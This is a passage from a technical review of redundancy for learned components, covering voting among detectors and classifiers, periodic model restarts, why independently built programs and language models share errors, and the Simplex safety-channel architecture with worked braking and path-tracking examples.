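| 4 | 88.6% | 39.4 | 95.0% | 60.9 |
| 5 | 90.3% | 37.4 | 95.6% | 55.9 |

Adding cameras raised coverage but lowered mAP by about 15 points. The affirmative rule did slightly better with five cameras, at 38.7, and the unanimous rule did worse, at 30.8.

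Much of the decline probably comes from comparing the side cameras' boxes with the objects' positions in the centre camera's image. For parallel cameras, a sideways offset of 0.6 metres shifts a car 1.8 metres wide by a third of its width in the image, at any distance. The IoU is then exactly 0.5, the limit for a match. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, an offset of only 0.3 metres reduces the IoU to 0.25, so a side camera's detector can locate the pedestrian correctly in its own image and still be scored as wrong. Nagao and Machida attribute the single side cameras' scores of 20.6 to 39.4 to displaced and hidden objects. A real system would have to convert the detections to common coordinates, such as positions on the road, before voting.

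Running different detectors on the same image avoids this problem, and four of them voting together scored 8.7 points higher than YOLOv8n alone. But RetinaNet, one of the four, scored 58.8 by itself, so voting gained only 2.1 points over RetinaNet. Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven detectors. The highest score was 57.1 under the consensus rule, which is below RetinaNet alone, and 59.3 under the affirmative rule.

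Coverage is also a limited guide to choosing detectors. By definition, it never falls when a detector joins the group, so a rise does not justify the addition. The group of three with the highest coverage, 94.7%, scored 55.7 under the consensus rule, and two of the pool's detectors each scored higher alone. Coverage can still help to shortlist combinations, because across the 35 groups it correlated with mAP under both the affirmative rule (0.72) and the consensus rule (0.61). Nagao and Machida recommend adding a detector that has low certainty with each existing member, because it is less likely to share their errors.

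All the images came from one simulated town. The experiments did not compare different weather or lighting conditions, so they cannot show whether the detectors still compensate for each other's errors in fog.

### Weighting votes by the severity of errors

Some errors are more dangerous than others. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 can cause a crash, while confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing hardly matters. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, set the weights of three classifiers accordingly. They gave every possible confusion between signs a severity score of 0, 1 or 10, then computed each model's risk:

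risk = sum of the severity scores of its errors / number of images.

Each model's weight is inversely proportional to its risk, which counts a severe error ten times as much as a minor one. AlexNet, for example, made 45 severe errors and 155 minor ones on 6,315 test images, so its risk was (10 × 45 + 155)/6,315, or 0.096. The weights calculated on a separate half of the test set were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

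Weighted soft voting classified 98.40% of ordinary images correctly and made 11 severe errors, while EfficientNetB0 classified 98.13% correctly and made 17. When Gao and colleagues split the same test set differently, severe errors fell only from 16 to 14. These differences amount to a few images in more than 6,000.

They also tested adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors. A mild attack that changes the image in one step reduced the accuracy of weighted soft voting by only 0.2 points. The table shows results for a stronger attack, which repeats smaller steps ten times.

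| System | Accuracy, normal | Severe errors, normal | Accuracy, attacked | Severe errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% | 33 | 46.9% | 539 |
| Majority | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.2% | 16 | 60.7% | 62 |
| Soft | 98.3% | 15 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted soft | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

Majority voting made over five times as many severe errors under attack as weighted voting, at nearly the same accuracy. This is probably because, when all three models disagreed, it defaulted to the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them. A poor rule for handling disagreements can therefore undo much of the benefit of voting.

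Gao and colleagues compare the voting systems with AlexNet, which makes the gain look like 15 points, but EfficientNetB0 is a better baseline. The weighted system reproduces EfficientNetB0's results exactly on normal images, as expected if EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the weight and so decides every vote. On attacked images, however, the weighted system scored 60.7%, while EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5% under the same type of attack. The single models and the voting systems therefore probably received different attacked images, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues do not state which model they computed the attacks on.

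The weighted row is therefore probably the best estimate of how EfficientNetB0 would have done on the images that the voting systems received. Compared with that estimate, weighted soft voting improved accuracy by 1.5 points and reduced severe errors from 62 to 48. The benefit was larger on a second set of signs, ArTS, where severe errors under the same attack fell from 49 to 15. Gao and colleagues did not test natural changes such as rain, darkness or dirt on a sign. Weights based on errors in normal images may also be wrong for such conditions, because the safest model in daylight may not be the safest at night.

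### Restarting models periodically

A vote protects the system only while most of the models are sound. If a memory error or an attack corrupts one model and nobody notices, a second corruption can give the wrong answers a majority. Wen and colleagues therefore combine voting with rejuvenation, which means restarting the models from a safe copy at regular intervals, even if they appear to be working correctly.

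In this design, a model is healthy, corrupted but still answering, or not responding. The system restarts an unresponsive model as soon as it detects the failure. Corrupted models are harder to detect, so a timer also restarts one randomly chosen model at a time. When three models are in operation, two must agree on an output. When two are in operation, both must agree, and if only one is left, the system accepts its output.

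Wen and colleagues corrupted each traffic-sign classifier by changing one number in its network, which raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 24.0%. They assumed that a healthy model becomes corrupted after 25 minutes on average and that a restart takes half a second. With a scheduled restart every five minutes, calculated reliability rose from 84.8% to 92.0% for one model, from 94.4% to 96.7% for two and from 90.3% to 95.3% for three. The three-model figures include the formula error described above.

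Wen and colleagues then tested the design in CARLA, with three sizes of the detector YOLOv5 on eight routes of about 30 seconds each. To fit the short runs, they corrupted a model after eight seconds on average and scheduled a restart every three seconds. They report no collisions in 40 runs with scheduled restarts and collisions in 33 of 40 without them. On one route, they also tried longer intervals between restarts. The car collided in one of five runs at five seconds, two at seven seconds and three at nine.

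The difference between 0 and 33 collisions is too large to be chance, but it shows the value of restarts more than that of voting, because both groups used three models and Wen and colleagues did not test a single restarted model on the routes. The corruption was also very frequent, and the scheduled restarts had a two-thirds chance of prioritising a corrupted model, which a real system could not always identify.

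The experiment also shows why withholding an output can be unsafe. When the models disagreed, the simulated car kept its speed and steering unchanged. That may be harmless for one frame on an empty road, but it is dangerous if a car ahead is braking and the disagreement continues.

The simulated faults were corrupted networks, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully account for changes in traffic or the environment. A restart would not normally help with such changes, because it reloads the same model. A detector that misses pedestrians in fog will still miss them after a restart, unless the system loads a different detector.

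## Why redundant models fail on the same inputs

Chen and Avizienis expected programs written by separate teams to contain few identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

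They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

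Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those 323, although the California program's overall failure rate was below one in a thousand.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when numerical precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail for this reason.

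Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other tasks. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* deliberately repeated this test with 48 programs that AI agents wrote from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The ratio is smaller than in 1986, but it understates the dependence because one program failed on more than 10,000 inputs, and the overlaps expected by chance between its failures and those of the other programs account for about three-quarters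 of the 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Using another programming language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

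### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Joint failures do not require any contact between teams. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built version fails on input x. On any one input, two separately built versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

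P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose 90% of a car-park camera's images are clear and 10% are dark. A newly trained model is wrong on 1% of the clear images and 41% of the dark ones, so its overall error rate is 5%. Two such models are both wrong on

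0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%

of images, almost seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts. The error overlap is 1.69/5, or 34%. It is much higher than 5% because 82% of the first model's errors occur on dark images, where the second model is also likely to be wrong. A two-out-of-three vote fails on 3.7% of all images, compared with 0.7% for independent errors.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the proportion of all possible versions that fail on a given input, so they assumed plausible distributions. In one example, where a single version fails on average 2 times in 10,000, a majority vote of five versions would fail about 100 times less often. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. They also showed that adding versions can make a system less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on any input where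 more than half of all possible versions fail.

### Different methods can do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

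Suppose a colour-camera model is wrong on 41% of dark images, and a thermal-camera model is wrong on 41% of images taken on hot afternoons, when people and cars stand out less from the ground. Each condition makes up 10% of the inputs, and each model is wrong on 1% of all other inputs. Both models still have a 5% error rate, but they are wrong together on only 0.09% of inputs, about a third of the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

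Negative correlations may be rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues still expect the difficulty of inputs to differ somewhat between any two methods. If the methods are equally reliable, this makes a pair with one version from each better than two versions from the same method. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, the mixed pair can fail more often than two A versions.

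Mixing methods can also make a two-out-of-three vote fail more often. Suppose night, rain and fog each make up 5% of inputs. A model built by method A always fails at night and in rain, one built by B in rain and fog, and one built by C in fog and at night. Each model fails on 10% of inputs, but two of the three fail in each condition, so the vote fails on 15%. A vote among three models all built by method A would fail on 10%.

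### The case for several versions without independence

As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* recounts, the software researcher Les Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated. Results from the Knight and Leveson programs support this. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

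Voting among the AI-written programs eliminated errors that only one program made, but not errors that several shared. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no voting group of three failed on more than 419.

These comparisons do not show whether putting the same effort into a single program would have produced a better result. Keeping teams separate can also do harm. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements, which all versions would inherit.

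### Shared errors in learned models

Learned models can share errors for other reasons too. Many train on the same public datasets and so lack the same rare cases. Labels serve as the specification, so if annotators consistently mislabel something, every model trained on those labels learns the same mistake. Models may also start from the same pretrained network or receive images from the same camera. Wen and colleagues measured a 37% overlap in errors between their traffic-sign classifiers, about six times the average error rate.

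In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied which wrong answers models choose. They used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models to about 12,000. The table shows how often, on average, two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a question.

| Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
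|---|---|---|
| 71 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and it rose with accuracy. Based on the regression, in the smaller group, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, they agree about 74% of the time.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Question writers include tempting wrong options, which makes random choice a low baseline for agreement. A mistake in the answer key also makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error, and such mistakes account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. The figures count only questions that both models missed, so they don't measure how often models fail on the same questions. They do matter to a voter, because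 identical wrong answers can form a majority.

Using models from different suppliers does not ensure that they fail independently. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which holds for a team that already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average score of about 75%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been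 right about 98% of the time, so it achieved roughly 40% of the possible gain over the average model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is almost no evidence of what a better voter could achieve. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer.

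Numerical estimates show in more detail the mechanism that Eckhardt and Lee described. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that can only be answered by estimation. On any given question, repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average answer. But that average was usually wrong, and combining more answers cannot correct it. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected from independent answers with no bias on any question.

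If two answers' errors have correlation ρ across questions, N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For copies of one model, ρ was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10. For different models it was 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth 1.65. Letting the copies debate did not help either. Three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% and left the shared error unchanged, so the agreement made them look more reliable than they were.

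### Why lower correlation may not be enough

Correlation is only one part of the joint error rate. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. The judgements came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but joint acceptance was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

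Suppose two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both are then wrong on 9.8% of claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. If the replacement has a 25% error rate instead, the joint error rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. A designer should therefore compare pairs by their joint error rate. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, that rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, a far larger spread than the average difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs.

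### When conditions change

Drift can increase joint errors just by making hard inputs more common. The table continues the car-park example, in which models are wrong on 1% of clear images and 41% of dark ones.

| Dark images | One model wrong | Both of two wrong | Error overlap | Correlation | Two-out-of-three vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.7% | 34% | 0.30 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 8.4% | 40% | 0.24 | 18.3% |
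| 100% | 41% | 16.8% | 41% | 0 | 36.6% |

The correlation falls to zero when every image is dark, because all the images are then equally hard. The vote still fails on more than a third of them, so a falling correlation does not mean redundancy is working better.

A new condition can also remove the advantage of using different methods. In the example with colour and thermal cameras, suppose fog now affects 10% of inputs that used to be easy, and each model is wrong on 41% of those. Each model's error rate rises from 5% to 9%, but the rate of joint errors rises about twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.8%. Tests that never included fog would not have shown this. Glare has a similar effect on models that share a camera, since they all receive the same washed-out image.

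In the rain test by Diet and colleagues, a single network was wrong on 27% of images and the ensemble of five on 22.5%. If five such networks had made independent errors, a majority vote among them would have been wrong on only roughly 13%. Detectors with different designs can also fail in the same weather. In at least 26% of the simulated settings in the weather maps by Li, Cao and colleagues, none of the three detectors was adequate. Those maps use average scores, so they do not show whether the detectors missed the same vehicles.

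*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested AI-written code on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Its overlap score, which is zero for independent failures, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. The rise is weak evidence that overlap grows in harder conditions, because the score also grows with the number of tests. There were about 21 edge cases per problem and only 10 ordinary tests, a difference that would have raised the score to about 3.0 even with no change in correlation.

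Concept drift can make every model wrong at once because they all learned the old answer. One question in the Colombian benchmark concerned a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and 14 of the 15 models got it wrong. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the training data. This is only one question, but adding more models trained before a change is unlikely to help with such errors.

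Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, in one hypothetical case, nine versions were enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion. When they made hard inputs more common and raised the highest failure rate on any input from 5% to 15%, the same target required 21 versions.

A team can check how drift affects its own system by running all its models on the same set of labelled images from clear and foggy conditions, then counting single and joint errors separately for each condition. Accurate models need a lot of test data because they make few errors. With a 1% error rate, 10,000 images yield only about 100 errors, and an overlap of 30% then has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Pooling clear and foggy images would give more errors to count, but it could hide a high overlap in fog.

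### Ways to make errors differ

Redundancy helps least when all the components come from the same model. When *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* combined three programs from one language model, voting delivered 27% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Varying the programming language raised this share less, from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt raised it only from 41% to 44%.

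Combining different models works better than combining copies of one model, but it rarely substitutes for choosing a good model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with groups of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best group of copies.

Using different architectures can reduce the correlation further. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*) trained several kinds of model on 2,000 small photographs of objects and animals. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. The models were deliberately small and not tuned for accuracy, so the result may not hold for production systems. Adding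 a model with weakly correlated errors also has limited value if it makes many more errors than the others.

Small differences in training data seem to do little to stop models failing on the same inputs. Li, Sarna and Lin also trained eight models to predict house prices, each omitting a different input variable, and their errors remained moderately to strongly correlated. Choosing training data that targets the first model's weaknesses is probably better. Aldomà and colleagues built their chain of road-sign models this way, but it gained only 4.8 points over the first model when it had to answer for every input.

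There is a stronger physical reason to use different sensors, because a thermal camera works without visible light and a laser can measure distance in the dark. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that different sensors mainly protect against joint hardware failures. The software behind the sensors can still share design errors, so a claim that their failures have low correlation needs its own evidence. The models can also learn the same errors from their training data. If annotators label thermal images by looking at the matching colour images, a pedestrian who is invisible in the colour image will be missing from the labels for both models.

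Models can also have different objectives. For example, one network could find vehicles while another marks the free road surface. An overturned lorry may not resemble any vehicle in the training data, but it does not look like empty road either. Littlewood and Miller's model explains why different objectives could reduce shared failures, though it cannot predict by how much. Heavy glare could still make both networks fail.

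A version with no learned parts, such as a rule that brakes when radar reports an object close ahead, cannot inherit errors from training data or labels. It may still share a sensor with the learned model, and its designers may have overlooked the same situations. Such a version can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the learned model. If a learned model is wrong on 5% of inputs and a simple rule on 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If two learned models are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and 34% of one model's errors are on inputs the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 1.7%. But the rule is wrong too often to be given an equal vote in a majority vote, so it is better suited to checking the learned model's output.

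## A simple safety channel behind a learned component

A simple rule can protect a system by limiting or replacing a learned model's output. It only has to separate acceptable outputs from dangerous ones, since finding the best output remains the model's task.

### Limits, default answers and recovery blocks

The simplest protection is a fixed limit. If a car park has 200 spaces, the software can reject any count below 0 or above 200. It can also limit the change between successive outputs, since 50 cars cannot arrive in one second. When an output breaks a limit, the software can clip it to the limit or discard it. Clipping works well for a motor command. If the model outputs 3 m/s and the limit is 1.5 m/s, the machine moves more slowly. Clipping works less well for the camera's car count, because if the software clips 900 to 200, it reports a full car park without any evidence for it.

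A default answer replaces a rejected output with a value chosen in advance, such as the most popular items on a media site. The default has to be acceptable whenever the system might use it, and what counts as cautious depends on the purpose. Groß and colleagues used a high default friction for the truck in front, but a truck calculating its own stopping distance needs a low one. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) doubt that the adaptive limits of Groß and colleagues would be acceptable for critical functions in aircraft, where regulations require safety margins for unforeseen conditions.

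A recovery block makes a second attempt before giving up:

1. The main model produces an output.
2. An acceptance test checks it.
3. If the output fails, a second model processes the same input.
4. If the second output fails too, the system tries another model or uses a default.

The second model runs only when needed, which uses less computation than voting but delays the answer when it does run. If each model takes 40 milliseconds and each test takes 5, the first attempt delivers its answer after 45 milliseconds and the second after 90. With a deadline of 80 milliseconds, the system would have to go straight to the default if the first attempt failed.

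The test and the second model both limit how many errors the safety channel removes. Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the test rejects 80% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones. The second model is wrong on 30% of the inputs that the main model gets wrong and on 9% of the others. If the system accepts the second model's answer without testing it, 2.4% of its final outputs are wrong: 1.0% where the test missed the main model's error, 1.2% where the test caught the error but the second model was also wrong, and 0.2% where the system replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even a perfect test would leave 1.5%, because both models are wrong on those inputs.

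*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a programmed rule that serves as a second attempt when a pedestrian classifier has low confidence. The rule treats any object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall as a pedestrian. The car will then drive too cautiously around some bins and signposts, but the rule will not exclude a real pedestrian. Applying the rule to every object would be impractical, but limiting it to low-confidence cases means it never runs when the classifier is confidently wrong.

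There is little evidence that such fallbacks work in practice. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025) reviews learned systems that plan work, such as the order in which machines process jobs. One system switched to a conventional search algorithm when a learned proposal failed its acceptance condition. Another had a simple backup procedure that never ran during testing. The review found many descriptions of fallbacks but much less evidence that systems recovered completely before the deadline.

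### How the Simplex architecture works

A system can discard a wrong count without lasting harm, but a wrong steering command may put a car in a position from which no controller can recover, even if a check rejects the next command. A safety channel for a moving machine therefore has to predict where the machine will be, as well as check whether the latest command looks reasonable.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems and update control software while it was running. It has a high-performance controller, which is now often a learned one, a simpler verified controller, and a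 decision rule. In each control period, the system does the following:

1. It measures its state, such as its position, direction and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The decision rule predicts the state that this action would produce by the next period.
4. If the verified controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the system carries out the action.
5. If not, the verified controller takes over.

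The recoverable region is the set of states from which the verified controller can bring the system to a safe condition without breaking a safety limit. If the system starts inside this region and every accepted action keeps it there, the verified controller can always bring it to a safe condition, whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers therefore do not have to verify the learned controller, provided they show that the measurements and predictions are accurate enough and that the verified controller behaves as their analysis assumes.

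*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned part may be very capable, but it controls the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The verified controller can be much cruder, such as one that brakes, hovers or drives at restricted speed. *GURU* (2026) applies the same idea outside motion control, to learned agents that do engineering work, with validated solvers as the backup and a rules engine that decides between them.

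### Finding the recoverable region

Engineers have three common ways to decide where the region ends.

The first uses the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller returns the system to a balance point, such as an upright pendulum. Engineers often estimate this region with a Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like quantity that is zero at the balance point, positive elsewhere, and falls while the controller is working. If V falls everywhere in the area where V(x) < 1, a system that starts there cannot leave.

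For a robot that follows a path, suppose

V = (e / 0.6)² + (θ / 0.5)²,

where e is its distance from the path in metres and θ is its heading error in radians. With e = 0.3 and θ = 0.3, V is 0.61 and the learned controller may continue. With e = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, V is 1.33 and the verified controller takes over, although neither value alone exceeds its limit of 0.6 or 0.5. This check takes very little computation, but the area it describes is often much smaller than the true region.

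Returning to a balance point does not guarantee safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that a robot may follow its path stably and still swing into an obstacle. The recoverable region must therefore exclude states from which the robot would hit an obstacle.

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertainty about where it starts and how it moves. If all of these states are safe and the system ends up in an area already known to be stable, the starting state is recoverable. The method can describe irregular regions, but each step slightly overestimates the set of reachable states, so the result becomes more cautious with every step. The calculation is also often too slow to run while the machine is moving.

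A barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The decision rule accepts an action only if h stays at or above zero. A safety filter uses the same function, but instead of handing over control, it makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps h from becoming negative. Finding a suitable function is difficult, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, warn that the filter's calculation may not finish in time. The filter can also switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, making the machine jerk.

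Averaging the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion but is hard to prove safe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose that when the learned controller's action violates constraints, the system should first send those constraints back to the controller and have it generate a new action. The safety channel takes over only if the new action also fails. They prove that this is as safe as immediate takeover, provided that the check never accepts an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available.

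### A threshold that works only on dry roads

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its speed is v, its brakes can slow it at a rate a, and τ seconds pass before they act. A suitable barrier function is

h = d − vτ − v² / (2a).

At 20 m/s, the car travels 6 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. On a dry road with 8 m/s² of braking, it needs another 25 metres to stop, so the verified controller must take over with at least 31 metres left. On a wet road with 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so the controller must take over with at least 56 metres left.

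If the engineers fix the threshold at 31 metres and the road is wet, the car has 25 metres left when its brakes begin to act. It hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = 14.1 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. The verified controller brakes as hard as it can and the decision rule follows its specification exactly. The failure is a functional insufficiency, this time in the safety channel, because the environment no longer matches the assumption behind the threshold.

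A fixed threshold of 56 metres would be safe on both roads, but on a dry road it would interrupt the learned controller 25 metres earlier than necessary. The decision rule also has to allow for the distance the car travels between checks. At ten checks a second, this is 2 metres, so the thresholds have to be 33 and 58 metres. Predicting the next state, as in step 3 of the Simplex procedure, has the same effect.

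### When the learned controller may resume

If the learned controller regained control just inside the boundary, the same error could immediately push the system out again. As with a router, the remedy is either a second threshold, so that control returns only in a smaller inner region (for example, when V has fallen below 0.1), or a minimum dwell time. For serious events, the system can wait for a person to confirm that it may continue.

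A long dwell time keeps the verified controller in charge, so its usual drawback here is lower performance. The path-tracking study by Jäger and colleagues shows that this loss can be large.

### What a robot gained and lost

In the 2025 path-tracking study, a simulated delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The learned controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The verified controller drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and used pure pursuit, a geometric method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead.

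To estimate the recoverable region, the researchers ran the verified controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.19 million simulations. Within the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from its path. They subtracted 0.05 metres from this limit, the distance the robot can travel in one control period, and used the result to restrict the region. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the time taken by the slowest recovery.

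A second learned controller was deliberately made unsafe by stopping its training early. The table gives results from 30 runs per controller on a track with square corners. Regulated pure pursuit is a conventional method that adjusts its speed and how far ahead it looks according to conditions.

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained, alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
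| Undertrained, with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Verified controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within 1 metre of the path, which neither managed alone. But on this track, the fully trained controller with Simplex was no faster than the verified controller by itself and strayed further from the path, so the learned controller added nothing useful. Regulated pure pursuit also stayed within the limit and was almost twice as fast.

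The dwell time probably explains much of the lost speed. In 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 metres, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. After a takeover at one corner, the verified controller therefore kept control for most of the way to the next. On a gently curving track, Simplex with the fully trained controller averaged 0.543 m/s, 9% faster than the verified controller alone, and its largest deviation was slightly smaller.

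The deviation of 0.936 metres also exceeds the 0.681 metres that the analysis predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which the simulated paths did not include. The robot stayed within its limit because the limit happened to be far enough above the predicted deviation.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two physical machines. In both, software called a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in one, while the safety monitor and the verified controller ran in the other, so a crash or attack in the neural network's part should not disable the safety channel.

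The first machine was an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. A small neural network kept it upright, and a conventional controller served as the backup. The monitor computed an instability index of the form xᵀPx, a Lyapunov function like the one above. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, it drifted towards instability under the network's control, and the backup stabilised it.

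The monitor also checked whether the network's answers arrived on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest answer took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so this check could matter. To save time, the researchers left out the prediction of the next state. They relied instead on the estimated region being smaller than the true one, and reported no problems in their experiments.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that followed a 20-metre course through corridors. Its safety channel used only lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. As the rover approached an obstacle, the channel limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person gave permission to continue.

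- When the network's output was a constant speed close to the maximum of about 3 m/s, the rover stopped before reaching the wall.
- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety channel triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds.
- In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s, the channel reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

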